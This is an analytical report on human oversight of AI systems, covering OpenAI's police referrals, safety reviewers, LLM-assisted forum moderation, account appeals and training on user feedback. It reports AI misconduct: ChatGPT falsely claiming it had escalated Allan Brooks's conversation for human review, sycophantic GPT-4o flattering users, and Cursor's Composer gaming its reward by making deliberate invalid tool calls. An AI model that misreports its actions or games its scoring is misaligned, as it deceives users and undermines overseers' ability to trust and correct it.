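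O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now report the account is open to the same doubt, because the company knew about the killings when she made it. A fairer test would mix Van Rootselaar's June 2025 file with similar files from users who never hurt anyone, and ask experts who don't know the outcomes which ones they would refer under the new criteria. The criteria would be a real improvement if the experts picked out her file and few others, but not if they referred nearly all of the files.

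The employees' warnings are stronger evidence, since they came before anyone knew what would happen. But the public learned of this disagreement because of the shooting. If staff often urged managers to report users who turned out to be harmless, a manager would have had some reason to discount one more warning. OpenAI has not published how often staff did this.

A referral might not have prevented the attack. According to Dupré, police had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed the family's guns. A report from OpenAI could have had more effect than usual, because officers already had reason to worry and could check whether there were guns in the house. But those officers knew things about the household that OpenAI did not, and the attack still happened. The Decoder reports that Van Rootselaar also allegedly simulated a mass shooting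 on the gaming platform Roblox. No company could see all of these signs, and the police could have combined them only if someone had passed them on.

### When the report is the mistake

Lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police catches more dangerous people but also more harmless ones. Suppose staff consider reporting 10,000 users in a year, of whom five will go on to attack someone. If they report four of the five and 3% of the rest, the police receive about 304 reports, 300 of them about people who would not have attacked anyone. If catching the fifth attacker means reporting 10% of the rest, the total rises to about 1,000. The additional 700 reports could be worth it to prevent a massacre, but only if the police can investigate 1,000 people as carefully as they would 304.

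Some of these visits would still be worthwhile, since some of the people may need urgent help or be threatening someone. But a visit can do harm, especially if officers arrive expecting a killer and find someone in a mental health crisis.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who allegedly told ChatGPT, during two months of conversations, that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 on condition that he wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son.

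His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may still prove to have been justified and to have protected a child. But if the lawyer is right, the investigators had less context than OpenAI's reviewers, who are supposed to read the whole exchange. The replies can matter a great deal. In the Tumbler Ridge conversations, ChatGPT helped write violent scenes and offered to continue them, so someone reading only the user's messages could not have told which ideas came from the user.

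Users also object to the surveillance that makes referrals possible. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report threats to the police, the journalist Al-Sibai described people as "incensed". By then, OpenAI had decided not to report Van Rootselaar. When that decision became public within the next six months, the company faced anger over it too.

People other than safety staff may also read conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models and that some of these chats contain sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the European Union's top court has made the company that collects users' data responsible for informing them. A user deciding whether to confide in ChatGPT has reason to consider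 this reading as well as safety review.

Courts can obtain the records too. OpenAI tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations sealed, citing the ongoing police investigation and a US law that restricts disclosing electronic communications. In *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, the Canadian lawyer Lee (2026) concludes from the ruling that people have a weaker claim to privacy over what they type into a chatbot because a company holds the record.

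These risks may stop some people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before telling a doctor, but not if they expect a police visit to follow. They might say nothing, or switch to a model on their own computer, where no reviewer would see the conversation. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar more than 500 times to seek outside help. That advice did not prevent the killings, but it might help someone else, and people who avoid ChatGPT won't receive it. OpenAI's referral figures cannot show how many people stay away, because conversations that never take place cannot be flagged.

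### What 200 referrals can show

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about two a day. As Rijo points out, OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether looser criteria increased the number. OpenAI also did not say which countries received the referrals, how many users staff had considered reporting, or how many cases led to an arrest.

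OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports as support, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. If the farmer spent 54 days in custody before August 13, police arrested him around June 20, so OpenAI must have made that referral before the third quarter began. His case shows that a referral can lead to an arrest, but the referral is not one of the 200.

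OpenAI publishes exact figures for other kinds of reports. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the main US clearinghouse for child exploitation between January and June 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of its police referrals over violence. The law requires companies to report child abuse material, and software can recognise a known image from its fingerprint. A referral over violence depends on a prediction, so its accuracy is harder to establish and the total alone is less informative.

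OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. It plans to include anonymised examples and data on how well its safeguards work, but has not committed to specific metrics. To estimate how many referrals were false alarms, it would need the police to report what they found after each one. Missed threats are harder to count because the company may never learn that someone it chose not to report later hurt another person. It learned of Van Rootselaar's second account only because her name was in the news.

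A useful report would include the number of cases staff escalated, the share they referred to the police and the outcomes the police were willing to disclose. It could also include how often managers rejected a recommendation to refer, which would show whether the disagreement over Tumbler Ridge was unusual, though not who was right.

### The people who read the conversations

In 2025, OpenAI said that a "small team" reviewed threats to others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. One woman, Sarah, used to feel that she "read people's diaries for a living".

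A backlog undermines a procedure that depends on recognising imminent danger, because a reviewer who opens a conversation three days after it was flagged may judge it correctly but too late. The company could clear the queue by spending less time on each case, but reviewers would then read less of the history that helps them tell fiction from planning.

The discussion about Van Rootselaar gives some idea of how much staff time careful review might take. If a dozen people each spent two hours on a case, they would use 24 working hours. At that rate, 200 cases a quarter would occupy about ten full-time employees. If those 200 were referrals and staff debated ten cases for each one, the work would occupy nearly 100. A small team can't give every serious case that much attention, so most decisions must rest on fewer people or less reading.

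The work can also harm the people who do it. The best-known evidence comes from an earlier stage of ChatGPT's development, when workers in Kenya labelled harmful text to help train a filter. They read graphic accounts of child sexual abuse, murder and suicide, according to Gizmodo's *‘That Was Torture;’ OpenAI Reportedly Relied on Low-Paid Kenyan Laborers*. PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave*, which draws on the same investigation by Time magazine, reports that workers described themselves as "mentally scarred". Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, said workers could see therapists individually or in groups at any time, but the workers told Time that they had only group sessions.

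These accounts come from a few workers at one contractor, so they don't show how common such harm is among the people who now review live conversations. The jobs also differ, since a labeller sorts passages of text, while a safety reviewer may have to decide whether a real person is about to die and may later learn that the decision was wrong.

Distress and exhaustion can also affect reviewers' decisions. Someone who has read violent fantasies all day may miss the one that sounds like a plan, or may start to see plans where there are none. Shorter shifts and regular breaks from the worst material could reduce both risks, but they require more staff. If reviewers leave because of the work, the company loses the people with the most practice at telling a violent story from a threat.

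## How local moderators and users apply their own rules

OpenAI's safety staff apply one set of rules to every ChatGPT user, but forum moderators often enforce rules specific to their own forum. On Reddit, for example, each community, called a subreddit, has its own rules and volunteer moderators. One subreddit may welcome a joke that another's moderators would remove, so a model that applies the same standard to both will misjudge the joke in at least one of them.

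A word's meaning also depends on who is using it. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reddit comment about body fat that began "fellow europoor here". A keyword filter removed the comment as racism, although the writer was using "europoor" about themselves.

Even within one community, people differ in what they find harmful. Kath and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3.5 a psychological profile of the reader along with each message. The profiles improved the model's labels by 1.5% to 4.4% on a standard accuracy measure, and the model could rate the same message harmful for one reader and safe for another. But when a message was profane and the profile suggested a neutral reading, the label flipped in up to 9% of cases.

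### Local rules, thresholds and partial delegation

The most direct way to adapt a model to a community is to give it the community's written rules. Reddit's new Rules Hub uses a language model to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a subreddit's rule, according to Horne (2026) in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*. Reddit's older tool, AutoModerator, looks for particular words or patterns. Moderators choose whether Rules Hub flags suspected violations for them or removes the posts automatically. Reddit tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities before opening it to all new communities in August 2026, according to Loupia (2026) in *Reddit lance un hub IA pour aider les modérateurs*.

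OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a similar model that any deployer can download. The deployer supplies a written policy along with the text to classify, and can change a rule by editing the policy instead of retraining the model. For example, a gaming forum could write a policy about posts that discuss cheating. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) adds that deployers can set their own definitions and thresholds.

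A moderator's written rule has less force than it appears to. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that models rank their developer's instructions above those of a deployer or user. The moderator's rule is one instruction in that hierarchy, and it may conflict with others the moderator cannot see.

Adjusting the threshold may not help much if the model doesn't suit the community. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, took a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments and applied it to Reddit. Even at a very strict threshold, only 58% of the comments it flagged were toxic. When they tried a version on a real subreddit, the moderators asked them to switch it off because of false alarms.

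Lai and colleagues proposed letting people choose which kinds of cases to hand to the model. They asked 240 online workers to search a collection of comments and choose at least ten keywords. For most participants, the model then flagged only comments that contained one of those keywords and that it judged toxic. The others wrote ordinary keyword rules, which flagged every comment containing a chosen keyword. A rule that flags every comment containing "you" would be useless, but on Wikipedia the model could tell personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word, so it was worth trusting on those comments.

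On both sites, this conditional delegation produced more accurate flags than the model alone. It beat keyword rules only on Wikipedia, where the model was already strong. On Reddit it did no better, and it did worse when the screen also listed the words the model relied on most. That list may have steered people towards a swear word that Reddit users often write harmlessly.

The experiment provides little evidence about misses, because comments without a keyword were not checked. The classifier is old, but a forum today could divide the work the same way, with software removing posts that have the wrong title format and a person reviewing suspected trolling.

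### A history forum that bans speculation

Suppose a history forum has the rule "No speculation" and gives it to a language model that can remove posts. A user asks why the Norse abandoned their settlements in Greenland. Someone replies that no surviving document explains it, then gives archaeological evidence for two theories: a colder climate and a weaker trade in walrus ivory. The model judges that the reply offers explanations nobody can confirm, and removes it.

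A moderator restores the post because historians have to weigh incomplete evidence. The model's interpretation fits the rule's wording, but the forum wrote the rule to keep out guesses and imaginary history, such as what would have happened if the Norse had conquered Canada.

Restoring the post corrects only one decision, and the model may remove a similar reply the next day, so the moderators rewrite the rule: "Remove replies that state a guess as fact or imagine events that never happened. Keep replies that admit uncertainty and cite evidence for each explanation."

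The new wording could let through a post that cites a book claiming aliens built the pyramids, so the moderators try it on 200 old posts, 50 of which they consider speculation. The old rule catches 45 of the 50 but also removes 20 acceptable posts. The new rule catches 41 and removes six acceptable posts. The moderators have to decide whether keeping 14 more acceptable posts justifies letting through four more speculative ones, or whether to add that the evidence must come from historical scholarship and test again.

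Neumann and colleagues warn that a community that keeps rewording its guidelines to prevent a model's misreadings may end up with whatever rules the software can apply. They also warn that moderators who no longer read ordinary posts may lose the knowledge of the forum that let one of them recognise the mistake about Greenland.

The test on old posts has another weakness, since it assumes that the moderators agree about which 50 broke the rule.

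### How often moderators disagree

Alipour and colleagues analysed five years of public moderation records from 24 subreddits, covering about 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove 3.7 million comments. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took conflicting actions on it. The records stop in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The subreddits had all chosen to publish their records, and many were political or controversial, so they don't represent Reddit as a whole.

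Disputed cases account for 13.5% of the actions, which the researchers describe as one case in seven. This overstates the share of comments in dispute, which was at most about 8%, because every disputed case contains at least two actions.

Few of these disputes were between people. In 87% of them a bot acted first and a human last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched the letters "tren", part of a ban on transgender topics. Only 8% of disputes began and ended with a human. (The paper also puts the share of disputes involving only humans at 54%, which cannot be right alongside these figures. It fits better as the human share of the actions taken in disputed cases.)

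Human moderators probably disagree more often than this, because the records show a disagreement only when a second moderator acts on the same comment. At least five in six comments received a single action. The records omit moderators who would have decided differently but never saw the comment, or saw it and did not act.

Among cases where moderators gave reasons, disputes were more common when the case depended on intent. Trolling, for example, made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Moderators seldom disputed rules about formatting or links.

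### How language models performed on disputed cases

Alipour and colleagues then tested six language models on 24,000 of these cases, half of them disputed. Each model received the subreddit's name, description and rules, along with the comment, and had to approve or remove it. The table gives macro F1 scores for three of the models. Random answers would score about 0.5:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini Flash | GPT-5 mini |
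|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only, no dispute | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Human corrected a bot | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Humans disagreed | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Bot involved, no dispute | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The models did poorly even on undisputed human decisions. They did about as badly on undisputed cases involving bots as on disputes between humans. Nobody may have checked an unchallenged bot decision, so the lack of a dispute is weak evidence that it was right.

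All six models were small or are now dated, and a current one might score higher. But some decisions are impossible to predict from the comment alone. In one disputed case, moderators removed a comment that did little more than call something "a good experiment". The reason must be in the thread or the user's history, which the models did not receive.

The researchers tried to measure this difficulty with RoBERTa, an older language model that they trained on the moderators' decisions. They compared the probability it gave the actual decision after reading the comment with the probability it would have given without reading it:

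information from the text = log₂(probability with the text) − log₂(probability without it).

If reading the comment raises the probability of the actual decision from 50% to 75%, the text supplies about 0.58 bits of information. If reading it lowers the probability to 25%, the score is −1, meaning the text was misleading. Disputes between humans scored lower than undisputed human decisions across almost the whole range.

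Alipour and colleagues conclude that these cases are inherently hard and that better models may not be enough. Their measurement supports only the narrower claim that the cases are hard for one older model reading a single comment. They did not test whether a model would do better with the whole thread and the moderators' earlier decisions.

### When a moderator's decision is the correct answer

To score the models, the researchers treated the last action taken in each case as the correct answer. The last action shows which decision stood, but it doesn't establish that the decision was right. In a dispute with two actions, the label would have been the opposite if the second moderator had not acted.

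The later decision may often be the better one. In 11,587 conflicts between two human moderators, the moderator who acted second had an average of 51 more days of experience in the role. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting novices. It could also mean that new moderators hesitate to reverse senior ones, in which case the later decision partly reflects rank.

Suppose two experienced moderators of the history forum independently judge 100 borderline posts and agree on 80. A model that matches the first moderator on 80 posts agrees with that moderator as often as the second one does. If the company counts the other 20 as errors and trains the model to match the first moderator, the model learns one person's view on questions the forum has not settled.

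The history forum could avoid this by recording both decisions and the reasons for them. Moderators can reverse the "entrenched" removal without debate because the filter made an obvious mistake. A conflict over the Greenland reply suggests that the rule is unclear, and a second moderator should agree before anyone rewrites the rule. Alipour and colleagues also suggest sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones.

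### Filters for one person

A personal filter has to satisfy only one user, but that user may not know exactly what they want. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes a tool that helps people write and refine instructions for a language model that sorts comments. The user starts with a short description, such as "political hate speech". The model then classifies comments several times, and the tool asks the user to label 20, prioritizing those the model classified inconsistently. The tool uses these labels to draft rules about what to catch and what to leave.

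When the filter later makes mistakes, the user can explain one that matters to them or choose from groups of similar errors. The tool suggests changes to the instructions and estimates how many mistakes each would fix or introduce. The user decides which change to accept.

In a laboratory study, 16 social media users compared Promptimizer with software that rewrote the instructions automatically. All 16 preferred Promptimizer, and on average they rated its changes easier to understand and more effective. Yet the resulting filters were about as accurate with either method, matching users' own labels on about 64% of test comments with Promptimizer and 63% with the automatic method. Users may have preferred Promptimizer because it let them fix the mistakes they cared about most, which an overall score wouldn't show, or because they had worked on the filters themselves.

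Wang and colleagues also gave the tool to ten YouTube creators for three weeks. The creators made 41 filters, including one for conspiracy theories on a channel about natural disasters. The channel's owner realised while labelling comments that "I myself don't have very clearly formed preferences". Some participants in the laboratory changed their minds about earlier labels. Even one person's decisions can therefore change, which makes them an unreliable standard for judging a filter.

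The filters often lacked context. They couldn't recognise off-topic comments because the model had no access to the video. One filter for personal attacks on a creator also caught two viewers insulting each other. The tool used a version of GPT-4 and cost about $20 to $30 per creator each week to run.

Creators could use a filter only to sort comments for themselves, which affects nobody else, or they could use it to delete comments or hold them for review. One participant was happy with a rough filter for finding useful questions but said that removing comments would require a precise one.

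### Correcting an AI companion

Users of AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner, often try to correct the model within the conversation. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2024) analysed 77 social media complaints about companions' discriminatory statements and interviewed 20 experienced users. One user had turned to a companion for comfort after being bullied, and it replied that fat girls in high school are nobodies.

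The users described seven methods. Some deleted part of the conversation or asked for a new reply, and some gave the reply a low rating. Others argued with the companion, corrected it gently or got angry. They could also edit the character's description, or step outside the role-play with a note in brackets asking the companion to stop.

Users found that deleting or regenerating a prejudiced reply worked only briefly. A note outside the role-play usually produced an apology, but the same prejudice could return. Many thought the effect of patient explanation lasted longer, although two users argued for hours without success and ended up distressed. Deleting the conversation also erased memories that users valued.

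These are users' impressions, and Fan and colleagues did not measure whether any method worked. One user's companion became gentler over many conversations but made discriminatory statements again when the user opened a new account. This suggests that such a correction does not carry over to other people who talk to the same character.

### The dispute over local control

The main argument for local control is that moderators have knowledge that a central system lacks, such as what a rule is for and which insults are jokes between friends. Neumann and colleagues add an argument about legitimacy. Communities govern themselves by debating hard cases, revising their rules and hearing appeals. A model cannot answer to members for its decisions, so the researchers believe it should only assist the people who can.

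But the same freedom lets a moderator who dislikes a group write that dislike into an instruction, which the software will apply to every post. Biased overrides can make a system less accurate as well as less fair. Members may not notice the bias, because some moderators keep their instructions secret to stop people from evading them. The forum that banned transgender topics may have done so to prevent abusive arguments, but the ban also stopped transgender members from discussing their own lives there.

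Local control also gives volunteers more work. Alipour and colleagues cite an estimate that Reddit moderators' unpaid labour is worth at least $3.4 million a year, and their records show how much of it goes into undoing bots' mistakes. Fan and colleagues worry that companies could use such efforts to avoid fixing their own products. People with the time, technical skill and emotional strength to correct a model would then get a better model than people who lack them.

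These objections are weaker when a rule concerns a community's purpose. If the history forum bans speculation, people who enjoy it can talk elsewhere. The objections are stronger when an override exposes someone to harm, especially someone outside the forum who had no say in its rules. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that central oversight has an advantage in such cases, because a platform can apply safeguards consistently and people can hold it accountable.

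### Limits that a local override should not lift

Some limits come from the law, such as the duty to report child abuse material, and others come from the platform. Reddit's staff can remove content that breaks its site-wide policy and, in extreme cases, close a subreddit or replace its moderators. In a comment from the records Alipour and colleagues studied, a user explains that Reddit was threatening to ban the community over posts that revealed a man's name.

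The model's developer can set further limits, since its instructions rank above local ones. This protection is weaker for tools like gpt-oss-safeguard, because OpenAI lets whoever deploys it choose the policy. A forum could write a policy that classed threats as acceptable, and the platform or the law would then have to stop the forum.

Neumann and colleagues would also protect people's right to appeal moderation decisions. This right matters because a platform's minimum standards mostly prevent moderators from being too lenient and do little for a member whose harmless posts a prejudiced moderator keeps deleting. An appeal would help only if someone other than that moderator heard it.

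A platform's rules can lead moderators to hold back acceptable comments, especially if they can't predict how staff will apply them. One subreddit began holding back every comment by default, blaming the "increased aggressiveness and unpredictability" of Reddit's enforcement team.

Moderators need a way to challenge the platform's decisions without being able to overturn them. Suppose a site-wide filter removes a Nazi poster from the history forum as hate speech. The moderators know the thread is analysing the poster as propaganda, so they should be able to escalate the case to the platform's staff and explain the context. If the filter instead removes a post giving a living historian's home address, the moderators should not be able to restore it, even if the address is accurate and the post cites a source.

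## What happens after an override

When the history forum's moderator restores the reply about Greenland, one post comes back. Other overrides close an account, change the product for every user, or become data for training the next model. They differ in how fast they work, whether anyone can undo them and what record they leave:

| What changes | How fast | Can anyone undo it? | What record remains |
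|---|---|---|---|
| One output or action | At once | Yes, if the reviewer acted before it had consequences | The conversation or session log |
| A conversation or account | Minutes to days | Access can return, but lost time cannot | The company's case file |
| A rule, threshold or model version for everyone | Hours to weeks | Usually, by restoring the earlier version | Version history, sometimes a public notice |
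| The next model | Hours to months | Only by discarding or retraining a whole version | One rating among a great many |

### A block that comes too late

Refusing a command stops it completely, but a user who asks for a new answer has already read the first.

*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders. Taylor reportedly came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. On April 25, 2025, he told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and provoke the police into shooting him. ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage his delusions and anger. Its safety filters then activated, and it urged him to seek help. Later that day, he reportedly charged at police with a knife, and they shot him dead.

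Nobody can know whether an earlier block would have saved him. But a company that tracked only how often its filters activated would count this conversation as a success, so the log also needs to include what the user had read before the filter activated.

### When a person takes over

In customer service, an employee can take over a conversation and write the remaining replies. Suppose an airline's chatbot has exchanged 40 messages with a traveller, promised a refund and cancelled the return ticket. The employee can prevent further mistakes, but the promise and the cancellation remain. An employee who reads only the last few messages may refuse the refund without knowing that the traveller has already booked another flight because of the promise.

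A summary written by the model would save time, but Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking such summaries against the raw log, citing research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own actions. The log should also mark where the employee took over, so that the airline can tell later who promised what.

Mitchell and colleagues connect the difficulty of taking over to what Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness people have when it fails. They recommend that staff regularly do the underlying task without AI. At the airline, staff would handle some ordinary refunds from start to finish, as well as the conversations that have already gone wrong.

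If the employee hands the conversation back to the model, the correction stays in the text the model reads. It may guide the model's next replies to that traveller, but not its replies to anyone else.

### Appeals and their results

In an appeal, the affected person requests an override. A banned Claude user who appeals can still delete the account and may be able to export its data, depending on the violation. A successful appeal restores access, but the user may already have missed a deadline while waiting.

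Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) puts the number of accounts it banned between January and June 2026 at 11.4 million, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. The earlier figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and from the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*:

| | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
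|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals more than tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become readier to correct them, or banned a different mix of people. The two older reports describe bans for breaking the Usage Policy, while the two newer ones also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. Someone wrongly banned for being in an unsupported country may find it easier to prove the mistake than someone accused of writing malware. The appeals and decisions counted in each period may also not match exactly, since staff may decide in July on an appeal from June.

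### Why the reversal rate does not measure accuracy

The 3.3% reversal rate from late 2025 covers only people who appealed, so it can't establish how often Anthropic was wrong overall. It could suggest that Anthropic was right about 97% of the time, but No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who lose access to their accounts, cites the same figures to show how widespread the problem is.

In the first half of 2026, there were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. If every unappealed ban was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts, or 0.4% of all the accounts it banned. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as Anthropic found appealed bans to be, the number would be about 1.2 million. These figures are not firm limits, because the staff who decide appeals can also make mistakes. They may uphold a wrong ban because a colleague or a classifier has already approved it.

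People who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. Users who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, which would make errors more common among appeals than among other bans. But a wrongly banned user with a free account may open another one or switch to a competitor instead, while a user who broke the rules and depends on the account for work has little to lose by appealing.

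Suppose two services each ban 10,000 users, receive 500 appeals and reverse 25 bans. The first wrongly banned 50 users, and half of them appealed. The second wrongly banned 1,000, but its appeal form was so hard to find that only 25 of them appealed. Both report a reversal rate of 5%, though the second made 20 times as many mistakes.

A company can measure how accurate its decisions are by reviewing a random sample of them, whether or not anyone complained. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes this method for Facebook and Instagram. Reviewers label a sample of the content that Meta acted against. Sometimes two people judge the same item and a third settles disagreements. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of the actions on Facebook and 92% of those on Instagram were correct. These percentages measure how well the decisions match Meta's own rules,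 and leave out violations that nobody caught.

Anthropic could also estimate how many of its bans are wrong, at modest cost. If staff reviewed 1,000 random bans and found 100 to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, give or take about two percentage points.

Reversal rates elsewhere are much higher. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users in the European Union appealed. Independent settlement bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Those cases came from a small and probably determined group of users, so the 52% can't be generalized to all platform decisions. Outside reviewers may also lack evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, says that in most account suspension cases, platforms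 are unable or unwilling to provide the content it needs to review their decisions.

OpenAI's main transparency page gives no totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes European complaint data in separate files. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that it counts some warnings as suspensions, so comparing its suspensions with Anthropic's bans would be misleading.

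### Allan Brooks and the report that did not exist

An appeal or complaint can work only if it reaches someone. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT. Over three weeks, it convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Google's Gemini helped him stop believing this. He then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened.

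In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analyses the full transcripts of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks asked whether this was true, it replied that it had manually triggered a flag. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it replied that the conversation was "marked for human review".

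ChatGPT had not escalated anything. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review and cannot see whether the company's automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he found ChatGPT's claims of escalation so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the feature.

Brooks questioned the claim, as a careful user would, but his only source was the model that had made it. A language model can write "I have reported this" whether or not a report exists. Users therefore need a reporting channel outside the conversation, such as a form that returns a case number and a status page that the model cannot write to, though the model can direct them there. Adler recommends giving chatbots a current list of their features and testing whether they describe their abilities honestly. That should make false claims rarer, but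 users would still need the case number to confirm that a particular report had arrived.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, whose response shows that an outside channel is not enough by itself. After an automated exchange, the first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He asked for immediate escalation to the safety or legal team and received a general message about AI making mistakes. He tried a third time, with files of problematic excerpts, and got no better response.

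OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the model's responses to people in distress. Those improvements may help the next user in Brooks's position, but the reply does not explain how a support employee would now recognise and escalate such a complaint.

In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's web form for reporting harmful answers. Researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin used it to report 20 answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In two weeks they received one reply, which did not identify the report it was answering (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*).

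All 20 reports came from one account. Someone may have read them without replying, but the sender couldn't tell. An automatic receipt for each report would at least have confirmed that it had arrived.

### Changing the product for everyone

OpenAI overrode GPT-4o for every user in April 2025, after an update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

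The quick change limited the harm while OpenAI made the slower, more complete one. Neither change could undo what people had done on the model's advice over the weekend. Returning to the old version also did not remove the underlying tendency, since Brooks's conversations took place the following month.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI launched the update and later called that the wrong decision. It has since promised to block a launch over this kind of human judgement even when the numbers look good.

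OpenAI published little information about the update at first. It admitted that it had not announced the update proactively and that its release notes had too little detail about the changes. It published the detailed explanation a week after the release.

### How a correction reaches the next model

A reviewer's correction can affect other people months later if a company trains a model on it. As OpenAI describes reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the answers are scored using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These signals may include people's judgements of earlier answers.

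OpenAI collects such judgements through Project Lily. Cox reports that hundreds of contractors read real prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. According to leaked documents, they train it to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human-like.

Suppose a user claims to have found a formula that breaks all encryption. The model could call it a historic discovery or suggest a test that could prove it wrong. A contractor who rates the second reply higher doesn't change anything for that user. But if many contractors make similar choices and OpenAI trains on their ratings, the next model should be more likely to suggest a test. Nobody could trace one of its answers to a particular rating, or remove that rating's influence without training again.

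Users lose some privacy in exchange for this improvement. The contractors don't see usernames, but Constantin reports that they can see a summary of the user's "memories", which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal information, but says the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. A summary that mentions a rare job and a small town could identify someone even without a name.

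A Lily contractor, unlike a safety reviewer, may read a conversation from a person who has done nothing to attract attention. Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, and the company answered only after publication, pointing to a help page. Two users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about their privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Anthropic also uses human review to improve its models, but says it does this only for users who have switched on the setting that allows it.

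### When approval counts as success

Companies can also learn from what users do, without paying anyone to write a judgement. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into reward signals, adjusts the model, tests it for serious problems and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, the method made the model's edits stay in users' code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

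Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer began making invalid requests deliberately, because discarded examples never received a bad score. It learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the scoring.

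Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use, because people trying to finish their work will complain. That depends on users noticing the tricks. A programmer will notice when an agent stops writing code, but may not notice when a plan leaves out a dangerous step.

Mitchell and colleagues' worry about training on tired users' approvals applies to the failures that users miss. Such training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make the next user even less likely to notice a problem. Suppose every plan deletes a folder, and users approve 80% of the plans that mention the deletion and 95% of those that don't. If each approval earns one point, the plans that don't mention the deletion score higher on average.

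Careless approvals are common enough to cause trouble. In Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. A company that trained a model on their answers would have labelled those commands as good.

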